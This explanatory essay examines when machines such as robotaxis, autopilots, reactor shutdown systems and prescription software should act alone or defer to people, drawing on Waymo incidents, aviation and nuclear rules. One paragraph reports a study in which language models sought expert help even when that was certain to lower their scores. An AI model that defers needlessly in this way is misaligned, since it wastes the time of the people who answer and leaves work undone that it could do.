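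The program needs to know only whether its chance of error is below the threshold, not the exact chance. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the question has two possible answers and referring it is a fifth as bad as getting it wrong. The program should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, and being 96% sure rather than 88% makes no difference. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

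Chow's rule gives referral a fixed cost, however likely the person is to get the case wrong. A later version, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), refers a case when the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Under this version, the machine keeps a case that is equally hard for both, because asking would add a cost without reducing the expected loss.

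People sometimes get referred cases wrong. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had been right to stop and refer the question. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which is little evidence of how often people do this but suggests that the human baseline around school buses is poor.

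Machines may also request help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions that they could answer alone or pass to an expert for a point deduction. Using an expert who is right 80% of the time and losing a tenth of a point for it yields 0.7 points on average, so a model that is more than 70% confident should answer alone. The models sought help even when doing so was certain to lower their scores.

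Asking for human help too often uses up the time of the people who answer, so it is less safe than it looks. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that on the day of San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, treating them as four-way stops, and only occasionally asked for confirmation, yet those requests overwhelmed the staff. In Chow's terms, the cost of referral had risen with the length of the queue, so the cars should have referred fewer cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the same problem for language models whose human experts are busy.

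Waymo had chosen its confirmation procedure early on, out of caution, and says it worked in smaller outages. After December, the company began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. In effect, a car now asks for help only when the chance of error is higher than the level that previously prompted a request.

### Faults that every car shares

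A substation fire left about 30% of San Francisco without electricity. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports almost 1,600 stoppages rather than that many separate cars. This is more plausible, since Waymo had only about 3,000 driverless cars nationwide and one car could stop several times. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Robotaxis held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

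This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many copies of a system fail in the same way, often at the same time. The delegation rule handles such failures badly if it counts the harm from each one separately. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any day, independently of the others. The fleet averages one breakdown a day and very rarely has more than five. A second fleet of 1,000 cars has a shared fault that stops all of them on one day in 1,000, so it also averages one breakdown a day.

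The two fleets would be equally good if each breakdown added the same cost. But cars that stop together block one another and the roads that a tow truck would use. If the cost grows with the square of the number of cars stopped, the shared fault costs about 500 times as much as the independent ones. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in the December pictures were blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing such a jam is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

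Shared faults also make a record less informative. The second fleet has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 days without a breakdown. Someone who counted those days as a million car-days and applied the rule of three would conclude that each car breaks down fewer than three times in a million days, when the true rate is once in 1,000 days. For a fault of this kind, the useful measure of exposure is the number of power cuts or storms the fleet has been through, which may be only a handful in a few hundred million miles.

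The faults can come from software as well as from the weather or the power grid. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behavior of other road users. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 driverless cars had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

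When a whole fleet shares a fault, the same repair can at least fix every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet between November 5 and November 17, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers who had picked up a bad habit. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had made the fix.

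A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools recorded 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Some may have had other causes, as when the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

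### Harm that nobody can undo

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, though no one was hurt.

Slowing down is usually a sensible response to a possible obstacle in the road, because it gives the car more time to stop. It helps much less in deep water, where the car may lose control and be unable to stop. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes a similar point about software that works through a series of steps. A person can prevent the most damage before the software commits to an action, so asking early matters more when an error might be irreversible. In San Antonio, asking remote staff at the edge of the water would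 have been far more useful than asking a few seconds later.

An expected cost can account for irreversible harm if someone gives that harm enough weight, but it doesn't show when the last opportunity to prevent the harm occurs. Waymo's interim remedy addressed this by using weather controls and map changes to keep cars out of places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The company recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars while it worked on a final fix. Flooding was still a problem in November, when Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. A stuck car is a less serious failure than one swept away by a flood, but it blocks a road that emergency crews may need during the storm.

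### Harm that moves to other people

The people who waited for the ambulance and the fire engines in San Francisco had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi, but an average counts harm to them the same as harm to passengers. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives an extreme example in which robotaxi passengers never die but the cars kill three times as many pedestrians as drivers do now. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. Three times that number is about 22,600, compared with the roughly 40,000 people who die on the roads each year. Total deaths would fall by more than two-fifths, but walking would be much more dangerous.

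When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A car may be very good at avoiding pedestrians in general and still have a dangerous fault around school buses. That fault may hurt nobody for a long time because children are not usually crossing when a car passes.

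### Koopman's case for several minimum conditions

Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents that share a cause or a group of victims. He argues that a low total number of deaths is not enough. In his hypothetical, driverless cars replace every human driver tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks the public would focus far more on the 10,000 children than on the 30,000 lives saved, and would have good reason to.

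One could try to repair the total by giving some deaths more weight. If human drivers caused no deaths of exactly this kind, counting each child's death as more than four ordinary deaths would be enough to reverse the verdict. Koopman rejects weights altogether. Once everything goes into one number, he argues, a company could save a passenger's life and spend the credit on ignoring red lights. He would set a minimum for each aspect of safety instead, and a car would have to meet all of them:

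- It causes no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, which is positive risk balance.
- It avoids crashes about as well as a competent professional driver.
- It does not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- It has no unresolved defect of the sort that leads to a recall.
- It obeys the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to.
- It does nothing that could cost a human driver their license.
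- It conforms to the industry's safety and security standards.
- It does not make transport as a whole more dangerous, for instance by drawing people away from buses and trains.

The conditions catch different problems. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. A regulator might find no particular defect that would justify a recall, yet the roads would be more dangerous than they are now, because most of today's drivers are older and safer. Positive risk balance would rule that fleet out. The fleet that kills only schoolchildren would pass on total deaths but fail most of the other conditions.

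The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks because it leaves out the option of repairing the cars. If engineers knew that every death involved speeding through a red light at a school crossing, they would know what to fix. The choice would then be between 10,000 deaths and far fewer, so people could object to the hot spot without valuing children's lives differently from anyone else's. If a repair were impossible, refusing the cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, some of them children's. Koopman predicts how the public would react to that choice but does not show that the reaction would be right.

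Several conditions are also harder to pass than one, even for a safe car. If each of eight independent tests wrongly failed a safe car 5% of the time, about a third of safe cars would fail at least one. To prove that a group suffering a hundredth of all injuries is no worse off, a fleet has to drive a hundred times as far as it would to show the same result for everyone. Conditions about conduct are easier to check, because cars break traffic rules much more often than they injure people. Within a few months, Austin's schools found a problem with how the cars behaved around school buses, although no child had been hurt.

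Regulators already act on something like Koopman's view. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had driven into the same construction closure on Highway 101, months after the company recalled its software over a similar mistake. Waymo pointed out that nobody had crashed or been hurt there, but the department was responding to a repeated mistake that could easily have killed a road worker.

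### The cost of waiting

Every condition that delays the sale of a safer driverless car leaves people driving in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tries to count the lives at stake. It compares allowing driverless cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

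| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale, compared with average drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early future, the cars also become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before buyers in the late future can get cars that are about as good. The other futures differ in how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early introduction saved more lives in all of them over the long term and in nearly all of them over the short term.

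That agreement across 500 futures is limited evidence because they all share an assumption that largely determines the answer. Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn mainly from being driven, so a small test fleet improves slowly and a large one quickly. Under that assumption, a strict threshold takes many years to meet. Waymo's results so far are more favorable to strict thresholds. With a few thousand cars, it has reached 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, which would pass the 75% test if injuries were the measure, although it has not yet proved any reduction in deaths. But Waymo could build that record only because regulators did not require it before allowing the cars on the road.

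For a fleet already this safe, we can estimate the harm from delay directly. If Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, which is a guess, and average drivers took over those miles for a year, there would be about 645 more injury crashes by the company's own baseline, or 54 a month. Halting the whole fleet while engineers repair one fault would therefore do substantial harm. A narrow restriction would do much less. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. That would remove most of the risk from the fault but only a small share of Waymo's miles. Waymo's flood remedy worked the same way. The conflict between Koopman's conditions and RAND's arithmetic is sharpest when the only choices are to allow the cars everywhere or nowhere.

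In RAND's article, Kalra says the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. If she is right, preventing hot spots can save lives even by RAND's measure. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the report.

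### Why people want machines to be safer than drivers

Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* cited an AAA survey at the end of 2017 in which 85% of baby boomers and 73% of millennials said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Koopman cites a 2025 AAA survey in which most people were still afraid. These levels of fear don't give a numerical safety threshold, but experts have proposed some. In the Science News article, Koopman argued that the cars should be 10 times safer than the average human driver, while Kalra argued for 10% safer and estimated that the lower threshold could save about 500,000 lives by 2050.

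Koopman's factor of ten was a margin for error. Nobody could accurately measure a car's safety before it went into service, so he wanted the estimate to be high enough that the car would still be safer than human drivers if the estimate was badly wrong. This is a good reason to require extra safety at a first handover, but it weakens as evidence accumulates. Waymo's record now leaves little doubt that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers do. It is less certain that they cause fewer deaths, so the case for a margin is stronger there.

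Some of the demand for safer cars follows from arithmetic. A driver who crashes half as often as average gains nothing from a car that is 10% safer than average, and should want one at least twice as safe. Most drivers may be safer than average, because a small number of very dangerous ones raise the average crash rate. Others will overrate their driving, and for them the demand is partly a mistake. Common-mode failures also justify some extra safety, because they make a machine's failures more costly than the same number of human ones. Under the delegation rule, a demand for cars 10 times safer is correct if a machine failure costs 10 times as much as a human one and delegation brings no saving.

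Azim Shariff, a psychologist then at the University of California, Irvine, gave Science News another reason, that people dislike risks they cannot control. He asked what would happen when a driverless car killed a 4-year-old in the back of her mother's car. Someone who gives up the wheel does lose control, but the child has no more control over a drunk driver in the next lane than over a robotaxi. If people outside the driverless car would still rather be killed by a human driver, they must have some other reason, such as wanting a person to blame.

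A mistaken preference can still do harm if it leads voters to ban a safer car. A company or regulator has reason to count the risk of a ban as part of the harm from a machine's failure, as Kalra does. Voters can't use that risk in the same way to justify their own preference, because the ban happens only if they react as predicted.

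## How did aviation, rail and nuclear power decide what to automate?

Aviation, rail and nuclear power mostly gave machines narrow jobs that people could not do in time or could not do at all, such as landing in thick fog or shutting down a reactor within seconds. They seldom waited for a machine to beat people on a safety record before giving it control. Regulators judged how engineers had designed and checked the machine and what would happen if it failed. The case for automatic landing came closest to the argument now made for driverless cars, but the pilots' record only set the target, and other evidence had to show that the machine met it.

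### Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule

American and European rules for certifying airliners require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. A failure that makes the crew's work much harder may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people once in 10 million, and one that would probably destroy the aircraft once in a billion. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

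The European guidance to the rule explains how the one-in-a-billion target was set. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion hours. The target therefore comes from a safety record, but that record covers whole airliners with crews aboard and does not compare a computer with a pilot.

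No manufacturer can show by testing alone that it meets such a target, because 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to complete the required three billion failure-free hours. For hardware, engineers instead multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that can be measured in a laboratory, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently, and two computers running the same software do not.

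Bishop and colleagues explain that, for software and other complex designs, Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that the developers followed good practice, instead of asking for a statistical argument. Guidelines called DO-178C set out that practice, and they are stricter when a fault would have worse consequences. At the top level, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements and test every condition in every decision to show that it affects the outcome. Many of the checks have to be done by someone who didn't produce the work being checked.

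Good development practice can't make software safe if its requirements are wrong. The software that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX worked as specified, but it relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aviation also learns from failures. Airlines have to report serious incidents, investigators analyze them, and accident rates have fallen for decades. Machine learning is hard to fit into this system because nobody writes a requirement for each of a neural network's millions of parameters. Bishop and colleagues say it undermines the established methods of verification. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was moving toward separate requirements for AI in each area of aviation by September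 2026.

### Landing in fog

British engineers developed automatic landing after the Second World War because fog kept closing London's airports. There was no record of pilots landing without seeing the runway to compare the system with, since the practical alternative was to cancel or divert the flight. British regulators instead started from landings in ordinary conditions, where pilots had roughly one fatal accident per million, and asked that the automatic system have no more than one in 10 million. Koopman later proposed the same tenfold margin for driverless cars.

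Engineers supported the claim with component failure rates, test landings and a design with three parallel channels, two of which could outvote a faulty third. In June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial flight. For several years crews used the system only when they could see well enough to take over, and regulators lowered the required visibility in steps.

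The approval covers the runway as well as the aircraft. The system follows radio beams, and in fog controllers keep other aircraft and vehicles out of areas where they would distort the signal. In clear weather they usually don't. In November 2011 the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 made an automatic landing in Munich while the airport was not protecting the beams. A departing aircraft disturbed the signal, and the 777 ran off the runway, though nobody was hurt. Thousands of successful landings in fog, with the beams protected, would have been poor evidence that this landing in better weather would be safe.

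### When the pilot must obey the machine

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will come closest. If a collision looks possible within about half a minute, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The United States made the system compulsory after a 1986 collision over a Los Angeles suburb killed 82 people.

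On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a cargo Boeing 757 approached each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone with some equipment down for maintenance, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

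The manuals had been unclear about which instruction took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. These rules transfer authority from the controller to the machine, but nobody based them on a count showing that TCAS makes fewer mistakes than controllers. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, so its instructions work only if both crews follow them, and a controller on the ground may not know what those instructions are. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, the result can be worse than if both had followed the same one. This argument applies only to tasks in which two parties must make matching moves within seconds.

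### Machines that wait for the pilot to fail

The case for Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system in American fighter jets, rested on a more familiar kind of safety record, that of human pilots. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* says the Air Force shelved the technology in the 1990s based on accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not converted accident counts into rates. After accounting for flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or had lost consciousness, and that this one system could address more than three-quarters of the deaths.

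By 2010 the testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560. That rate would be far too high for an airliner's controls, but it is low enough here because the system acts only when the pilot is about to crash. The greater danger is an unnecessary pull-up during low flying or in close formation. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third.

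The Air Force began installing the system in 2014 and expected it to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16. By July 2020 it had already saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to the Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL. In later counts, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. In two of the saves, which the Air Force Safety Center described to Popular Science, the unconscious pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete it. None of these totals includes needless pull-ups, so they measure only the system's benefit.

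Garmin's Autoland does a similar job in small aircraft, landing the plane when the pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it also starts by itself in some cases, such as after a long automatic descent prompted by low cabin pressure, as The Air Current explains. According to King Air Magazine, the first confirmed use in service came more than five years after regulators first certified it in 2020, so they did not wait for a record of real emergencies.

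On December 20, 2025, a twin-engine King Air with no passengers lost cabin pressure shortly after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland switched itself on and landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver, according to the aviation magazine Flying. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only 5% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same result, but the company that had installed Autoland said the landing moved it from theoretical to proven. The landing was also supervised. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the two pilots were conscious, put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged. Approving Autoland still makes sense, because a passenger whose only pilot is unconscious has almost nothing to lose by activating it.

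### Flying an airliner with one pilot

Manufacturers have asked EASA to consider a much broader handover. On long flights, one pilot would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone for up to two and a half hours with the autopilot on. Later, a single pilot would fly the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of whether either arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout, and the researchers finished it in June 2025.

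Researchers began by listing what a two-person crew does in situations ranging from smoke in the cockpit to a sick passenger, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They gathered evidence from literature reviews, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the larger experiment, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios, one with a passenger whose illness grew worse and one in which two hydraulic systems failed. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the junior pilot had to decide when to call for help.

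When the passenger fell ill, four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the passenger had a heart attack and a doctor asked for an immediate landing. The procedure also barred captains from touching the controls or joining decisions for 15 minutes after waking, because people think poorly just after sleep. Five of the nine broke this rule. One lone pilot planned to divert to Lisbon, where the airport had closed, and realized this only after the captain returned.

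The researchers treat that last error as a sign of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are, but it is weak evidence because the captain of another crew overlooked the same closure after returning to the cockpit. No crew flew the scenario with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether lone pilots make more mistakes. Most of the lone pilots did not find the workload high. Rutten and colleagues say that nine crews can reveal possible hazards but not how often they would occur. The second experiment, which EASA published separately, had only five crews. It found no difference in how they handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

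*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The researchers could not judge how well new cockpit systems would compensate for the missing pilot, because manufacturers had not given them details of those systems. European airlines already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up, and the report treats several of the risks as similar to those of such naps, but lasting longer.

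The autopilot would fly the cruise whether one or two pilots were on duty, so its excellent record could not settle whether one was enough. With only one, less help would be available when the autopilot disconnects, when someone has set it wrongly or when the pilot falls ill. The lone pilot would have to manage the problem while waiting for a colleague whose thinking might be impaired for up to 35 minutes. The existing record was also built up under supervision, with two pilots on duty nearly all the time.

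An old calculation in aviation medicine shows how much the second pilot contributes to safety. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly airliners if their chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of flight time is so close to the ground that a collapse is immediately dangerous, so the chance of a dangerous collapse is about one in 10 million per hour. If the other pilot fails to take over once in 100 such cases, the result is one crash in a billion hours. Without the other pilot or a replacement, the rate would be 100 times higher, or one crash in 10 million hours.

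Some crash data support the calculation. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American figures for the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the second pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases, all with a single pilot, and 32 deaths. However, these figures come from accident files, which may omit lone pilots who recovered in time. By the rule of three, 51 successes are also consistent with a second-pilot failure rate as high as 1 in 17, so they don't confirm the assumed 1 in 100.

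An airliner cruising on autopilot will usually keep flying while its pilot is unconscious, but Simons (2025) warns that a sudden collapse might be catastrophic if the other pilot is asleep and nobody wakes them in time. Total incapacitation is rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. That is still 45 times the target rate for catastrophes of one per billion flight hours, so an automatic system would have to keep the aircraft safe in about 98% of cases. Partial incapacitation is a harder problem. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, but the survey did not define it and the answers probably include plain tiredness. Cameras and heart monitors do not yet detect incapacitation as well as a colleague, who takes about 90 seconds to notice it in a simulator and can ask questions if something seems odd.

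EASA now wants new cockpit technology to be proven beneficial in ordinary two-pilot flights first. This is a cautious way to find faults, and engineers could compare a monitor's alarms with what the other pilot noticed. But the record would still come from supervised flights, and total pilot incapacitation is so rare that an airline might wait decades for one case.

The number of people at risk also matters. European rules generally require two pilots in commercial aircraft that have jet engines or more than nine passenger seats, though they allow one pilot to fly certain small jets. The single-pilot report gives the number of potential deaths as a main reason for treating large aircraft more strictly, as the delegation rule would suggest.

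Regulators can also withdraw such permission after decades of operation. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rescinded an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets. The exemption was 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions. By late October the FAA's administrator supported looking for another way to approve single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

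### Driverless metros

French law requires a new or modified metro to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to comparable systems already in service. "Globally" means the comparison covers the whole system. Suppose an existing line has three deaths a year from people falling onto the track and one death every ten years from collisions. A driverless line with doors along the platform edge might have one death from a fall every two years and one from a collision every five. Collision deaths would double, but total deaths would fall from 3.1 a year to 0.7, so the new line would pass. The principle works like positive risk balance and, like it, can hide an increased risk to one group.

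Equivalence is easier to argue for a metro than for a car because the two metro lines being compared do nearly the same thing. Trains run on fenced track with no cyclists or oncoming traffic, and the signaling system tracks each train's position and sets how far it may go. If something fails, the train can usually stop where it is. Bishop and colleagues put self-driving metro trains at the easy end of their range of autonomous vehicles and consumer cars at the other. They add that metro systems face less pressure to change quickly, so their safety record stays relevant for longer.

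Cities also removed the driver's tasks one at a time. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, trains ran automatically between stations while an operator closed the doors and watched the track. In 1981, Kobe in Japan opened a line with no staff on its trains, and Lille in France followed in 1983. When Paris converted its oldest line, it installed platform doors first. In 2011 and 2012, it ran driverless trains alongside driven ones until it had replaced all the driven ones. By 2018, the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, with about 1,000 kilometers of track.

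Those figures show how widely cities use driverless trains, not how safe the trains are. Even a better safety record would not prove that software drives better than people, because platform doors prevent falls whoever is driving. Driverless trains occasionally fail. In Osaka in 1993, one failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept the motors from receiving the command to change direction, and a train set off backward into the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was going the wrong way. On a closed track, the engineers could trace the cause and add a check for it.

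### Nuclear shutdown and the first half hour

A nuclear reactor can become dangerous faster than its operators can understand what is happening, so a protection system shuts it down automatically if sensor readings of its power, temperature or pressure pass a limit. In the most common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current lets the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down.

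False alarms are costly, so many plants use four sets of sensors and shut down when any two agree. If each set has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, independently of the others, the chance that at least three miss it is about 4 in a million. As with aircraft, a shared fault can make the real risk higher than this calculation suggests. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the sensors correctly signaled a shutdown, but both breakers that should have cut the current stuck. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

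Despite such cases, many countries do not let plant designers rely on quick human action. The safety analysis gives operators no credit for anything they do in the first 30 minutes of an accident, though some older rules used shorter periods. Operators may still act during that time, but designers must show that the plant would stay within its safety limits if the operators did nothing. The delay allows for the time people need to work out what has gone wrong. A widely used American handbook from 1983 puts a crew's chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event at 1 in 10 after ten minutes and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. These figures rest largely on expert judgment because real accidents are too rare to provide a measured rate of human failure.

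At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically and emergency pumps began adding water about two minutes into the accident. The operators misread the water level and cut the flow, and about half the core melted. The accident supports limiting how much designers rely on people under pressure, but it also shows that a rule for designers doesn't stop operators from making things worse.

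Stopping the chain reaction is the easier part of making a reactor safe, because the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and cores melted in three reactors that a count of successful shutdowns would have included.

Nuclear regulators ask for statistics where feasible. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants evidence of good development practice and also independent checks that include statistical testing. Such testing is feasible because no single system has to be almost perfect. To show that a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, engineers must run about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Adding an equally reliable system of a different design would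 bring the combined failure rate to one in a million, if the two systems fail independently.

### The industries compared

| | Airliners | Driverless metros | Reactor shutdown | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one serious failure | Up to several hundred deaths | Often injuries, with a whole trainload at risk | A melted core and evacuation of the area | Usually one or a few people hurt |
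| Exposure | Tens of millions of flights a year | About 1,000 km of track by 2018 | Few real emergencies, but many possible simulated ones | 271 million Waymo miles by June 2026 |
| Control of the environment | High, except for weather | Very high | High, except for floods and earthquakes | Low |
| Fallback | Duplicate systems and a second pilot | Stop the train | Drop the rods, then keep cooling | Stop the car and ask remote staff |
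| Main basis for approval | Limits on failure rates, and development practice | Overall equivalence to existing lines | Redundant design, development practice and some testing | A safety case, followed by the driving record |

Robotaxis, unlike airliners and reactors, have accidents often enough for a safety record to be persuasive. But they lack the protected surroundings that made many earlier handovers to machines manageable, and stopping in the road is a worse fallback than stopping on a fenced track.

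## What can be compared in medicine, where errors are poorly counted?

Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers because both have crash records. Nobody knows how often doctors harm patients when renewing prescriptions, so there is no human rate to compare with the software's. Companies and regulators use substitutes, mostly how often the software agrees with doctors or handles test cases correctly. Utah let an AI system start renewing prescriptions in January 2026, largely on evidence that it agreed with doctors. The strongest evidence that medical AI improves patients' health comes from trials in which the software advised a doctor, so it is weak evidence about software working alone.

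### What driving has and medicine lacks

Driving has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, but medicine has several possible units, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a drug harms one in 1,000 patients per year of treatment. A service that renews it for 30 days at a time will have about one harm per 12,000 renewals, and one that renews it for 90 days will have about one per 4,000. Measured per renewal, the second service looks three times as dangerous, although its patients take the same drug and are harmed at the same rate.

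Reporting is also much weaker in medicine than for driverless cars, whose crashes companies must disclose. Hospitals mostly rely on staff to volunteer reports. In a 2011 study in the journal *Health Affairs*, Classen and colleagues searched 795 patient records from three American hospitals for signs of harm and found 354 cases. The hospitals' voluntary reports had recorded four. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by 47%, but a similar correction in those hospitals would have multiplied the rate of harm by almost 90.

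A crash is obvious at once, but a prescription renewed in error may cause no visible harm for months. Long-term use of the steroid prednisone, for example, can thin the bones. When a patient on several drugs gets worse, the cause may be the disease, a drug or both. The doctor who treats the problem may also not know that software renewed the prescription.

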